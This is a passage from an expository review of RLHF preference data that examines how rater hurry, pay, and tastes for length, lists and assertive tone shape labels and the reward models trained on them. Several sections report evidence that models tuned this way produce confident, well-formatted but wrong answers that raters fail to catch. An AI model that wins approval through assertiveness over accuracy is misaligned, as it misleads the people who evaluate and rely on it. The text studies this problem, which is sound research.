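The third row of the table matters most for training a reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the short, right answer scores 1.10 higher than the long, wrong one with careful raters and 0.62 higher with the coin flips. When careless raters pick the longer answer, the long, wrong answer scores 0.20 higher, so training will favor it.

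Coin flips alone can't cause such a reversal. If a share η of judgments is careful, and careful raters prefer an answer with probability p, then

observed share − 1/2 = η × (p − 1/2)

An answer that careful raters prefer stays ahead for any η above zero, although its lead shrinks.

A leaning that raters share stands out more clearly from random error as the number of labels grows. Near an even split, a share based on 100 independent labels is typically off by about five percentage points, and one based on 10,000 labels by half a point. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers a leaning that moves a share from 50% to 53%, a lead of about 0.12. With 100 labels, this shift would be hard to distinguish from random error. With 10,000, it is six times the typical error, so the reward model can learn it as reliably as a real preference. The paper concerns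 raters under emotional strain and offers a hypothesis without data on raters, but the arithmetic applies to any leaning that raters share.

Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. In one of their illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, and the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the average leaning but makes it harder to measure. No one has measured this correlation among raters for RLHF, but *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) warns that raters' mistakes can be correlated, in a discussion of errors caused by limited time, attention or care.

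Reward models tolerate a lot of random error. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that their performance held up until random flips had reversed 30–40% of the labels, while their predictions drifted toward 50%, as the formula implies. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels randomized scored 0.804 on the benchmark RewardBench, close to its score with clean labels. It scored 0.757 with half the labels randomized and 0.532, near chance, with all of them randomized. Systematic shifts in the ratings also did little harm, but these were uniform, like a strict grader taking a point off every answer. The experiment therefore doesn't cover the error that hurried raters might make, such as favoring long answers over short ones.

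Random error still does some damage. In the simulated control tasks of *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), adding more preference data seemed to make results worse when the labels contained errors. In a feeding task, the reward learned from faulty labels matched the true reward better in situations like those in the training data, but worse in the situations that mattered for the later reinforcement learning.

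Developers' standard methods nevertheless treat raters' errors as random. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that the usual formula includes a setting for how consistently raters choose the better answer, and that developers typically fix it at one value for all comparisons. Lowering that value moves every predicted choice closer to a coin flip. The setting can't describe raters who dependably choose the longer answer, so the reward model can fit their labels only by scoring longer answers higher.

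Inconsistency in real ratings doesn't look purely random, at least on questions of value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that it leaned in particular directions in two datasets. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful.

Assuming that errors are random can also mislead a company about which raters are careless. Liu and colleagues assume that careless raters choose at random, and so will agree with themselves only half the time when they see the same pair twice. They propose repeating some pairs to identify these raters. But a rater who always takes the longer answer would agree with herself every time and appear careful.

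## Experiments that change how an answer sounds

The psychology of persuasion predicts that raters take length and confidence as signs of a good answer. If they do, changing how an answer sounds should change their verdict even when its accuracy stays the same. Some researchers have tested this by having a chatbot write answers in different tones or at different lengths and comparing people's judgments of the versions. Others have compared people's judgments of fluent but unreliable chatbot answers and of better answers from another source. These experiments test how people judge answers, not what a reward model would learn from those judgments.

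### Which mistakes lower a score

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo first studied which mistakes raters penalize. They had four chatbots (MPT 30B, Falcon 40B and two sizes of Cohere's Command) summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Together with human-written reference texts, this gave them 900 outputs. One group of crowdworkers checked each output for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, going off topic, repetition and false statements. A separate group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

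The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each error lowers the overall score when the other errors stay the same. Refusals lowered the score most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that changes what the article reported, lowered it much less. Four of the ten errors had no weight, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs, so the result doesn't show that raters would tolerate them.

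Factual errors may have had a low weight because raters noticed false claims and forgave them, or because they didn't notice them. The regression can't separate these explanations because it uses errors flagged by other crowdworkers. Those crowdworkers agreed with one another least about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94), which are easy to spot.

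Some pairs contained a decoy, an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the decoy below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked decoys as false or self-contradictory more often, even though being off-topic doesn't make an answer either of those things. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters first formed a general opinion of an answer, which then influenced how they judged each error.

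Instructions made some difference. Crowdworkers who had checked for specific errors gave overall scores that matched those errors more closely than the scores of those who had not. Guidelines like the leaked ones for Bard, which told raters they need not check facts rigorously, may therefore affect raters' scores as well as the time they spend.

### Errors in assertive answers

In their second study, Hosking and colleagues added a hidden instruction before each prompt. One told the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another to respond authoritatively, as if it knew the topic very well. Others asked for simple words, as if to a child, or technical language, as if from an expert. Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat replaced the human-written texts, for a total of 1,500 outputs. Crowdworkers who did not see the instructions rated the outputs, and another group confirmed that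 the instructions had changed the tone and complexity as intended.

The researchers checked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group saw a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
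| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer than a third as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, although the researchers found about twice as many. Crowdworkers also saw inconsistency less often in assertive answers (2.6%) than in cautious ones (8.5%), while the researchers saw it more often in assertive answers (19.3%, compared with 14.6%). Complex language had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors barely changed with the complexity of the language, while the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex answers.

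The crowdworkers' figures are low partly because the researchers used the most common verdict on each output, which dropped any error that only one rater in four noticed. This lowers the figures for every tone, so it doesn't explain why crowdworkers judged the assertive answers more accurate.

Other features of the design are more troubling. If the researchers spread their 300 checks evenly, they checked about 60 outputs per instruction and found about 6 wrong answers among the cautious outputs and about 14 among the assertive ones. They were also checking their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, so raters were judging different claims as well as a different tone.

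Raters' scores for quality had a correlation of 0.68 with their scores for assertiveness and 0.53 with their scores for complexity. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell which way the influence runs. The form's wording adds to the doubt, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a good answer is likely to persuade people. The hidden instructions give better evidence about cause. Answers written to the cautious instruction received the lowest quality scores, and those written to the assertive one scored slightly higher than answers with no instruction.

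Hosking and colleagues also compared the models with one another. Among answers of equal rated quality, those from Llama 2 sounded more assertive than the rest, and those from Command 52B sounded less assertive. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without the same reinforcement learning. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality. The evidence is weak because the two models differ in size, developer and training data, and the comparison doesn't include a version of Llama 2 from before RLHF. Raters' preferences had shaped both models, so the difference may have more to do with the training method than with the raters. Command does show that an answer can score well without sounding as assertive.

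### One answer at three lengths

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came closer to changing only the presentation. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice or trivia questions, then wrote nine explanations of each answer, one for each combination of three levels of stated confidence and three lengths. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 words for the short ones. The briefest were about nine words long, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

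In this experiment, 179 people each saw 40 questions, with one version of the explanation per question, and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. Their estimates rose with each step in stated confidence. People also trusted answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones, and trusted the bare statements least.

The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the analysis favored no difference between the two. Long explanations made wrong answers more believable as well as right ones.

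The participants had little else to go on. When they answered the multiple-choice questions with the model's help, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time and were right about as often as the model was. Those judging trivia answers were told not to look anything up. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether length would sway raters who can check an answer.

Longer answers are not always more convincing. In the first study by Hosking and colleagues, raters gave longer outputs higher scores only until the outputs became repetitive. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with GPT-5. In that study, 24 professionals read the model's explanations of 15 critical-thinking questions and judged whether each response was correct. In seven of the responses, the researchers had replaced the conclusion with a wrong one and left the reasoning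 intact. According to their statistical model, participants had a 25% chance of recognizing a wrong response when it was short, 54% when it was of medium length and 31% when it was long. They had a 71% to 81% chance of accepting a correct response.

These figures are imprecise. The researchers sorted the explanations they had into thirds by word count instead of writing each one at several lengths, and the longest had only 150 words. Only seven explanations were wrong, which leaves two or three for each length, so the medium ones may have come from easier questions. It is more certain that people paid $70 an hour often accepted a conclusion that the reasoning above it did not support.

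### Fluent answers against better ones

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) compared human answers to 517 questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with answers from the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. Checking ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence, they found incorrect information in 52% and unnecessary text in 77%. This took about 216 hours, or some 25 minutes per answer, including time spent assessing completeness, concision and consistency with the human answers.

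Twelve programmers, mostly students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with the accepted human ones, shown in identical formatting. They had 20 minutes for up to eight questions and completed about five. They could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT. They failed to recognize incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven of the twelve attributed such failures to ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, readable solutions.

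Still, participants preferred the human answer in 65% of comparisons and rated the human answers as more correct, by 4.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale. With tools for checking and some knowledge of the subject, they mostly favored the more reliable source. Kabir and colleagues stress that 77% of the ChatGPT answers that people preferred were wrong, but five of the eight ChatGPT answers they were shown (63%) were wrong. The gap between 77% and 63% could be chance in a study this small.

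*An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) reached nearly the opposite result on Stack Overflow questions. Its researchers preferred ChatGPT's answer on 97 of 130 questions and judged none of the answers from either source "fundamentally wrong". Kabir and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting any answer with a mistaken statement as incorrect. Programmers who can fix a small mistake may reasonably prefer the clearer answer.

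*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes small open models that the researchers trained on conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowdworkers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and judged overall quality. They rated around 70% of the best models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

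Training greatly changed the model's style. The underlying model used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and the trained model did so in 81%. GPT-4 judged 57% of answers to have an authoritative tone before training and 98% after. But the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers without expertise or much time can miss the errors in a confident, well-structured answer.

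The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because the crowdworkers did not rate the benchmark answers. The 255 prompts may have depended less on factual recall than the benchmarks did, and the researchers left out coding prompts because crowdworkers couldn't judge them reliably. Training also made the models much better at following instructions, which is a good reason to rate them highly. Wen and colleagues later measured how often people accept wrong answers before and after RLHF, which tests the effect of training more directly.

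### Newer models and hedged answers

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that hedging is only a weak sign that a model's answer is wrong. The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. A rater who distrusted hedged answers would be right about most of them but would miss three quarters of the wrong answers.

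People respond to hedges that appear in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants accepted 59% of an AI partner's mistaken turns when it didn't hedge. When the researchers hedged exactly the mistaken turns, acceptance of those turns fell to 34%, while acceptance of the correct turns hardly changed. But when the AI hedged based on its own uncertainty estimates, it hedged 13 correct turns along with 29 mistaken ones, and the hedges had no significant effect. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that people told right answers from wrong ones better when the stated confidence matched the model's internal probability, based on an analysis of only the responses where the two happened to match.

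*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarizes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges made people's own answers more accurate, but reduced their confidence in the model's answer and their willingness to act on it. If raters score answers by how much they trust them, they could rate the hedged version lower even though it is more useful. If two answers contain the same mistake and only one is hedged, a rater who prefers the unhedged one is rewarding bluffing, even if she is right that the hedged answer is unreliable.

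Not every experiment finds that signs of confidence matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared four versions of an interface that showed a model's uncertainty in different levels of detail. Participants' confidence in the model's answers did not differ significantly among the versions, with average ratings from 3.4 to 3.6 out of 5. They were more confident when the model was right, so they had some other way to judge it. Judging by its title, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found a result contrary to the usual pattern. People may be more suspicious of an accusation than of a fact about history, and if so, the effect of confidence depends on what the model is confident about.

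### Time and pay in these experiments

The main experiments kept time and pay the same for every version of an answer, so they can't show how much of the effect is due to hurry. The study by Wen and colleagues has the same limitation.

Some of the participants were probably hurrying anyway. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for scoring a pair of outputs and £0.60 for checking a pair for errors, and median pay was more than £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical rater scored a pair in under 84 seconds and checked one for errors in under three minutes, although raters were instructed to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google when checking. Because the fee was fixed, a rater who spent ten minutes looking things up would have earned £3.60 an hour. The trivia participants in the explanation-length experiment received $5, or about $12 an hour, which implies they spent under 40 seconds per question.

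People still made errors under better conditions. The programmers in Kabir's study had about four minutes for each pair, and Friedman's professionals earned several times as much as crowdworkers. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But comparing these studies can't show the effect of time or pay, because their tasks, models and participants all differ.

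In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), participants rated genuine or hallucinated answers, and only some had search results beside the answers to make checking easier. Those with search results were more confident in their ratings of the genuine answers, but greater confidence does not mean the ratings were more accurate.

Confident answers may also make people rush. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 people answered ten questions, and some could revise each answer after seeing a model's answer and its stated confidence. Revising raised this group's accuracy from 62% to 70%, but raised their confidence more, from 69% to 85%. Over the rounds, they also began to give their first answers, before seeing the model's, faster than the other participants did.

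## Measured time, attention and pay in rating studies

No one seems to have published a study of preference labels that randomly assigns raters to different time limits or pay rates, though a laboratory or vendor may have run one privately.

Cost is unlikely to be the reason. If unhurried raters picked the longer of two equally correct answers 55% of the time and hurried raters did so 65% of the time, about 370 independent judgments per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A real study would need more because judgments by the same person are not independent, but at 30 cents a pair, even 2,000 judgments would cost only $600 in rater pay.

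The closest evidence comes from experiments that varied time or pay in other tasks and from studies that recorded how raters worked without varying either.

### Experiments on time

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared people's decisions with and without a visible timer. Some participants had no AI help, some saw an AI's advice before deciding, some saw it only after making their own decision, and some got a mixture. Without AI help, people took about a third less time under pressure, and their accuracy hardly changed (58% without pressure, 59% with it). The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a drop in accuracy of several points.

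With or without the timer, people who saw the advice before deciding relied too heavily on it more often than people who saw it afterwards. Preference raters are similar to the first group because they read the chatbot's answer before working out their own. If the result carries over to them, removing the time limit would not by itself stop them from accepting wrong answers.

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants with enough time were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and position of information sources. According to the reported statistics, time accounted for about 6% of the variation in overall evaluation scores that other factors left unexplained, a clear but modest effect. Chatbot access may have reduced the benefit. Among participants with enough time, those who could use a chatbot throughout scored 34.0%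 on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without one. The researchers urge caution about this difference because the effect of chatbot access was small.

The two experiments had conflicting results on whether hurry makes people less accurate, but their tasks differ too much for either result to be evidence against the other. Neither experiment tested whether people under pressure give more weight to length or tone.

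### Experiments on pay

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) offered some workers a bonus for accuracy in an image-labeling task, but clear instructions improved accuracy more than the bonus did. Workers with clear rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for those with incomplete rules and 74.9% for those with only general standards. The bonus raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points overall. Its effect was significant only for workers who also had clear rules, whose accuracy reached 87%.

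An accuracy bonus does little for raters who don't know what counts as accurate. The question "which answer is better?" is more like a general standard than a clear rule, so higher pay alone might do little to improve preference labels. But a rater who doubts a date can look it up, while a person labeling an image may have nothing further to check. Paying raters for the two minutes a check takes could therefore matter more than extra pay did in image labeling.

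Only one of these experiments used preference labels. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) mixed check questions with known answers into a preference task for 90 raters on the recruitment platform Prolific. Some check questions told the rater which option to select, and others were ordinary-looking pairs with a clear winner. Raters who got every check question right also did better than the other raters on the remaining pairs, and the gap was larger when the check questions looked ordinary.

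The researchers interpret the larger gap as a sign that ordinary-looking checks influence raters' behavior more, but it could also mean that these checks are better at identifying raters who were already careful. The experiment varied the type of check but not the amount of pay, so it can't show the effect of a larger bonus.

Their mathematical model suggests a limit to bonuses of this kind. If a company pays a bonus for passing a test made of many check questions, a rater whose effort is well above the pass mark will almost certainly pass, so she can work less carefully until she is only just above the mark. The bonus therefore encourages only about as much care as the test requires, which is very little if hurried raters can pass it.

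For check questions, the researchers use the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain, because its predictions there match human choices more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they examined. If that model favors long answers, some of these pairs will be ones in which the longer answer won. A rater who always picks the longer answer would do well on those checks and earn the bonus. The researchers suggest having experts filter the candidate questions, which would help if the experts looked for this problem.

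Other studies have paid every participant for accuracy, so they show only that people still make errors when offered a bonus, not whether the bonus reduces those errors. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment of eight answers from an AI that was right half the time. They still accepted many wrong answers, especially when they saw an explanation that argued only for the answer. Explanations that gave points for and against the answer led to the least misplaced trust.

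Whether such a bonus is large enough to make checking worthwhile depends on what the participant's time is worth. Suppose, as before, that checking raises a person's chance of being right from 60% to 85%, and that her time is worth $18 an hour. A 25-cent bonus then raises her expected pay by 6.25 cents if she checks, which covers about 12 seconds of work. The bonuses that Wen and colleagues offered were much larger:

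| Task | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Checking time the difference covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging an AI's answer (false-trust study) | 25 cents | Nothing | About 12 seconds |
| Reading question (Wen) | $3 | $1.50 | 75 seconds |
| Program, verdict given with full confidence (Wen) | $9 | $1 | 6 minutes 40 seconds |

The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues had good reason to use much of their ten minutes, yet raters in that study still made more errors when judging the model's outputs after RLHF than before it. Low stakes therefore don't fully explain those errors, although higher pay might have prevented some of them. A student who was purely guessing about a program could expect $5 by claiming full confidence but received only $2 for admitting she was unsure, so the students' stated confidence is less informative than their verdicts.

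### How long a judgment takes

Some of the best timing data come from *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study that tried to predict individual raters' choices with a language model. Its 32 raters, professionals on an in-house team, compared answers from a public preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022 and judged which was more helpful or more harmless. The median judgment took 47.0 seconds for helpfulness and 48.0 seconds for harmlessness.

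These raters had training and prior experience, worked without a vendor's limit of three or five minutes, and could take a break after every ten conversations. Quick judgments can therefore be normal even among professionals in good conditions. But the conversations were only three to five turns long, and many probably contained nothing that needed looking up. Raters who complain about having five minutes for an essay-length text are doing a different task.

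At 240 words a minute, a rater can read 192 words in 48 seconds. In another study, pairs from the helpfulness half of the same collection averaged 356 words including the prompt, which would take 89 seconds to read. The comparison is rough because the two studies selected their conversations differently, but it suggests that many of the professionals skimmed.

The recorded time may also be too short. He and colleagues removed idle pauses of more than 30 seconds to exclude breaks. A rater who spent a minute checking a fact in another window could look idle, and the log would omit that checking time, which matters most here.

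Longer tasks don't always give better judgments. In *JudgmentBench*, the median comparison of two outputs took 1.92 minutes, while scoring with an expert-written rubric took 4.73 minutes. Yet comparisons were better at identifying the output that researchers had designed to be higher quality, with raters picking it 66.9% of the time. Their advantage over rubric scoring was similar across subsets of the data that differed in annotation time. However, about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with output length, which was a useful guide to quality in this data, so extra time may have helped less.

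### What raters read

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded which parts of an answer raters read, which a log of total time doesn't show. They blurred the text on the screen, and raters revealed it by moving the mouse. Three hundred people on Prolific each judged ten pairs of answers, choosing the more helpful one and then giving a reason. Three raters judged each pair. The method approximates eye tracking, but some participants in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down.

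Raters tended to skip the ends of answers, and they skipped more words in the answer they rejected (21.7 on average) than in the one they chose (15.6). De Langis and colleagues suspect that raters often recognize the worse answer early and stop reading it. That would be sensible if the early part was bad enough to justify rejecting the answer regardless of the rest. But a rater who stops early may also reject an answer without seeing a correction or useful warning near the end, or choose one without seeing a mistake in its last paragraph.

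In 54% of trials, raters went back to the prompt or an answer after leaving it. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases, to the prompt in 26.1%, and to the rejected answer in 25.4%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% looked at their chosen answer last. They seem to have been confirming a choice they had nearly made. A rater would have to read a favored answer skeptically to find a mistake in it, and the mouse records can't show whether anyone did.

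Raters who re-read something were more likely to agree with each other, while those who went back and forth between the two answers were more likely to disagree. Raters who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. The share of words read did not differ significantly between raters who agreed (58%) and those who disagreed (57%).

This last result is reassuring only if agreement is a good measure of quality. Two raters who skip the endings and prefer the longer answer will agree with each other. The study did not establish which answers were correct, so it can't show whether skipping led to errors. Overall agreement was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the new raters matched the original dataset's label 59% of the time.

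The pay gave these raters little reason to take their time. They earned a flat $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs that averaged 300 to 350 words each. Reading every word once at 240 words a minute would take 12.5 to 14.6 minutes, which works out to $12 to $14 an hour before counting the time spent on the tutorial and on choosing between responses. Because everyone received the same fee, the study can't show whether a higher one would have led people to read the endings.

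### Why quick judgments can look better

In records of ordinary rating work, quick labels can easily be more accurate than slow ones, even if hurry makes raters worse, because raters decide quickly when a pair is easy. This could happen, for example, if extra time helped on hard pairs and made no difference on easy ones.

| | Right on easy pairs | Right on hard pairs | Share of pairs that are easy | Right overall |
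|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick judgments | 95% | 60% | 80% | 88% |
| Slow judgments | 95% | 70% | 20% | 75% |

Quick judgments come out 13 points ahead of slow ones, although every rater would do at least as well by slowing down. Raters who disagreed may have read more slowly for the same reason, since people take longer on close calls. A company that discarded its fastest labels could lose many of its best ones. Comparing raters with one another doesn't remove the problem, because a quick rater may know the subject better.

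People tend to take longer over difficult choices, so psychologists have used decision times to estimate how strongly people prefer one option to another. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to reward models by training a model to predict larger differences in score for pairs that raters had decided faster. Since raters differ in speed and long answers take longer to read, they compared times only within the same rater and among pairs of similar length.

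In simulations, the response-time method matched standard Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% as much data. But the simulations generated those response times from a known strength of preference. On MultiPref, a real dataset of 10,461 pairs with four judgments each, response time performed poorly. Agreement among the four raters was a much better guide to strength, and improved the reward model's score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over the standard method. Raters' descriptions of their preferences as "slight" or "clear" gave a gain of 0.6 points, which could be chance.

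Kaufmann and colleagues think response time may have failed as a signal because MultiPref's raters also had to rate strength, judge separate qualities and justify their choices, and the recorded time covers all of these steps. A simpler task might give a cleaner signal. Still, the result is a reason not to treat recorded time as a measure of care when studying rushed rating, even after adjusting for the rater and the length of the text.

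### Close pairs and hidden differences

A slow judgment and an even split between raters can both mean that two answers are about equally good. They can also mean that one is much better and that raters can't easily see why. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, makes this distinction in a mathematical model of rating. It extends the Bradley-Terry formula by writing the log-odds of choosing an answer as

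default tendency + attention × true difference in quality

The default tendency covers anything that influences raters regardless of quality, such as the order of the answers or a familiar format. Attention is zero when raters notice nothing relevant, and grows as the difference becomes easier to detect. If the true difference is 2 and attention is 0.1, the log-odds are 0.2 and about 55% of raters pick the better answer. A true difference of 0.2 with attention of 1 gives the same 55%, so a developer who has only the choices can't tell which case applies.

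Xing shows that the number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better grows with the inverse square of raters' attention, so halving attention requires about four times as many labels. If spending twice as long on each pair let raters read and check properly, and this doubled their attention, the developer would get more information from the same total rating time. Whether extra time has this effect is an empirical question that the model leaves open.

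More labels don't help when attention varies from pair to pair. Suppose answer A is correct, B is a tidy answer with a subtle mistake, and C resembles B but contradicts itself. Raters have to check the answers to see that A is best, but the contradiction is easy to notice when B and C are side by side. Say 52% of raters prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 85% prefer B to C. A wins both of its comparisons. But if every pair gets the same number of labels, the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their total wins, and B has more (48% + 85%) than A (52% + 55%). B's score is about 0.37 higher than A's. Xing gives an example with the same structure, in which the majority is right about every pair and the reward model still ranks the answers wrongly.

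Raters who had time to check A might prefer it more strongly, and the reversal could disappear. Response times could in principle help to find such cases. In a second dataset, of perceptual comparisons, Xing found that response times contained information about the size of the difference that single labels did not, and that raters' sensitivity to differences varied sixfold. But those raters compared things they could see, whereas a rater who misses a false date in a fluent paragraph may decide quickly and feel sure because she never noticed anything to check.

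### Consistent raters and correct ones

Researchers can also look for careless labels by checking whether raters give the same answer when asked again. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should test this before treating ratings as preferences. They draw on survey research in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, apparently because they had no settled opinion. In the two datasets they studied, removing the least consistent raters shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

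Their paper also states that time pressure encourages snap judgments, but it supports this with citations rather than an experiment of its own. It cites a 1981 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which it uses elsewhere as evidence that wording changes choices, and Anthropic's 2022 paper on training an assistant. The claim may well be right, but their data measure how consistently people rate values and harm, and don't show that hurry caused the inconsistency.

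Consistency also can't establish that a rater is judging the right thing. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Her ratings would be stable but would measure something other than what the developer intended.

Some instability probably comes from forcing people to choose when they have no preference. In a study by He and colleagues, raters could choose a neutral option, and did so for 31.1% of helpfulness judgments and 43.9% of harmlessness judgments. Among the ten raters who did both tasks, those who chose it often in one tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.73). If a task offers only two options, raters with no preference have to pick an answer anyway. Length or tone could then decide the label, even for a careful rater with plenty of time. Some of those picks would do no harm because the answers are equally good.

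### Experts and crowdworkers

Comparing well-paid experts with crowdworkers seems like a natural substitute for an experiment on pay. MultiPref allows this comparison because each pair has two judgments from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers. If the experts chose long wrong answers less often, the dataset could show that expertise, or something that goes with it, improves labels.

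A comparison between better-paid experts and crowdworkers could not show that pay or time caused the difference in their ratings. An expert may recognize a false claim at once, and so judge faster and better than a crowdworker who spends ten minutes searching. Experts may also have different tastes, such as a dislike of padding, that are unrelated to checking claims. And better-paid work may attract more careful people, in which case raising existing raters' pay would have less effect than the comparison suggests. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign short and long time limits within each group, and do the same with pay.

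## What preference datasets and reward models favor

The two largest public releases of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, contain about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons, far more than any experiment on raters. Researchers can use such datasets to check whether raters favor lists or a confident tone, and whether reward models trained on those choices do too. But the datasets usually record which answer won and not how long the rater spent, so researchers can't use them to tell whether rushing causes these preferences.

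### How an audit works

In an audit, researchers look for features that predict which of two answers a rater chose. They measure a feature in both answers and fit a logistic regression:

log-odds that A wins = constant + β × (feature in A − feature in B) + γ × (words in A − words in B)

β estimates how much the feature shifts choices between answers of equal length. Without the length term, β for lists would include some of the effect of length, because lists appear mostly in long answers. Any other property missing from the formula can cause the same problem, and correctness is usually missing because nobody has checked the answers.

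Older audits tested features that researchers had thought of in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) extracted features automatically from seven datasets. The researchers turned each answer in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a small network to describe each difference with about four of 32 possible features. A language model read the pairs in which a feature was strongest and wrote a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another language model applied the description to new pairs, and the researchers kept only descriptions that matched the feature in those pairs. They then ran the regression with length held fixed.

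The audit also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. Its results therefore mostly concern advice, opinions and creative writing, where choosing a list over a paragraph may be a matter of taste. The audit doesn't show how often raters chose a well-formatted wrong answer over a plainly formatted correct one.

An audit's findings depend on its method. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an earlier approach, in which a language model reads preference pairs and proposes principles that would explain them. When Movva and colleagues ran it on the Arena data, none of the principles it proposed involved formatting, which their own method identified as one of the strongest influences on preferences in that data.

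### Length, lists and doubt

Length is the simplest feature to measure. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) report that the chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of a test set of 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that rate corresponds to a score 0.32 higher for the longer answer.

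For the other features, the table gives effects that Movva and colleagues estimated with answer length held equal. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, between how often an answer wins when it has the feature and how often it wins when its rival does. Because they shuffled the order of the answers, a figure of +19 means that answers with the feature win roughly 59.5% of the time and lose 40.5%.

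| Dataset | Who chose | Formatting | Doubt or certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Recruited raters | No such feature found | Expresses uncertainty or deflects: −14 |
| PRISM | Recruited raters | One answer without lists or steps: +5 | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering: −10 |
| Community Alignment | Recruited raters | Prose instead of lists: −48 | Says the answer depends on the person: +1 |
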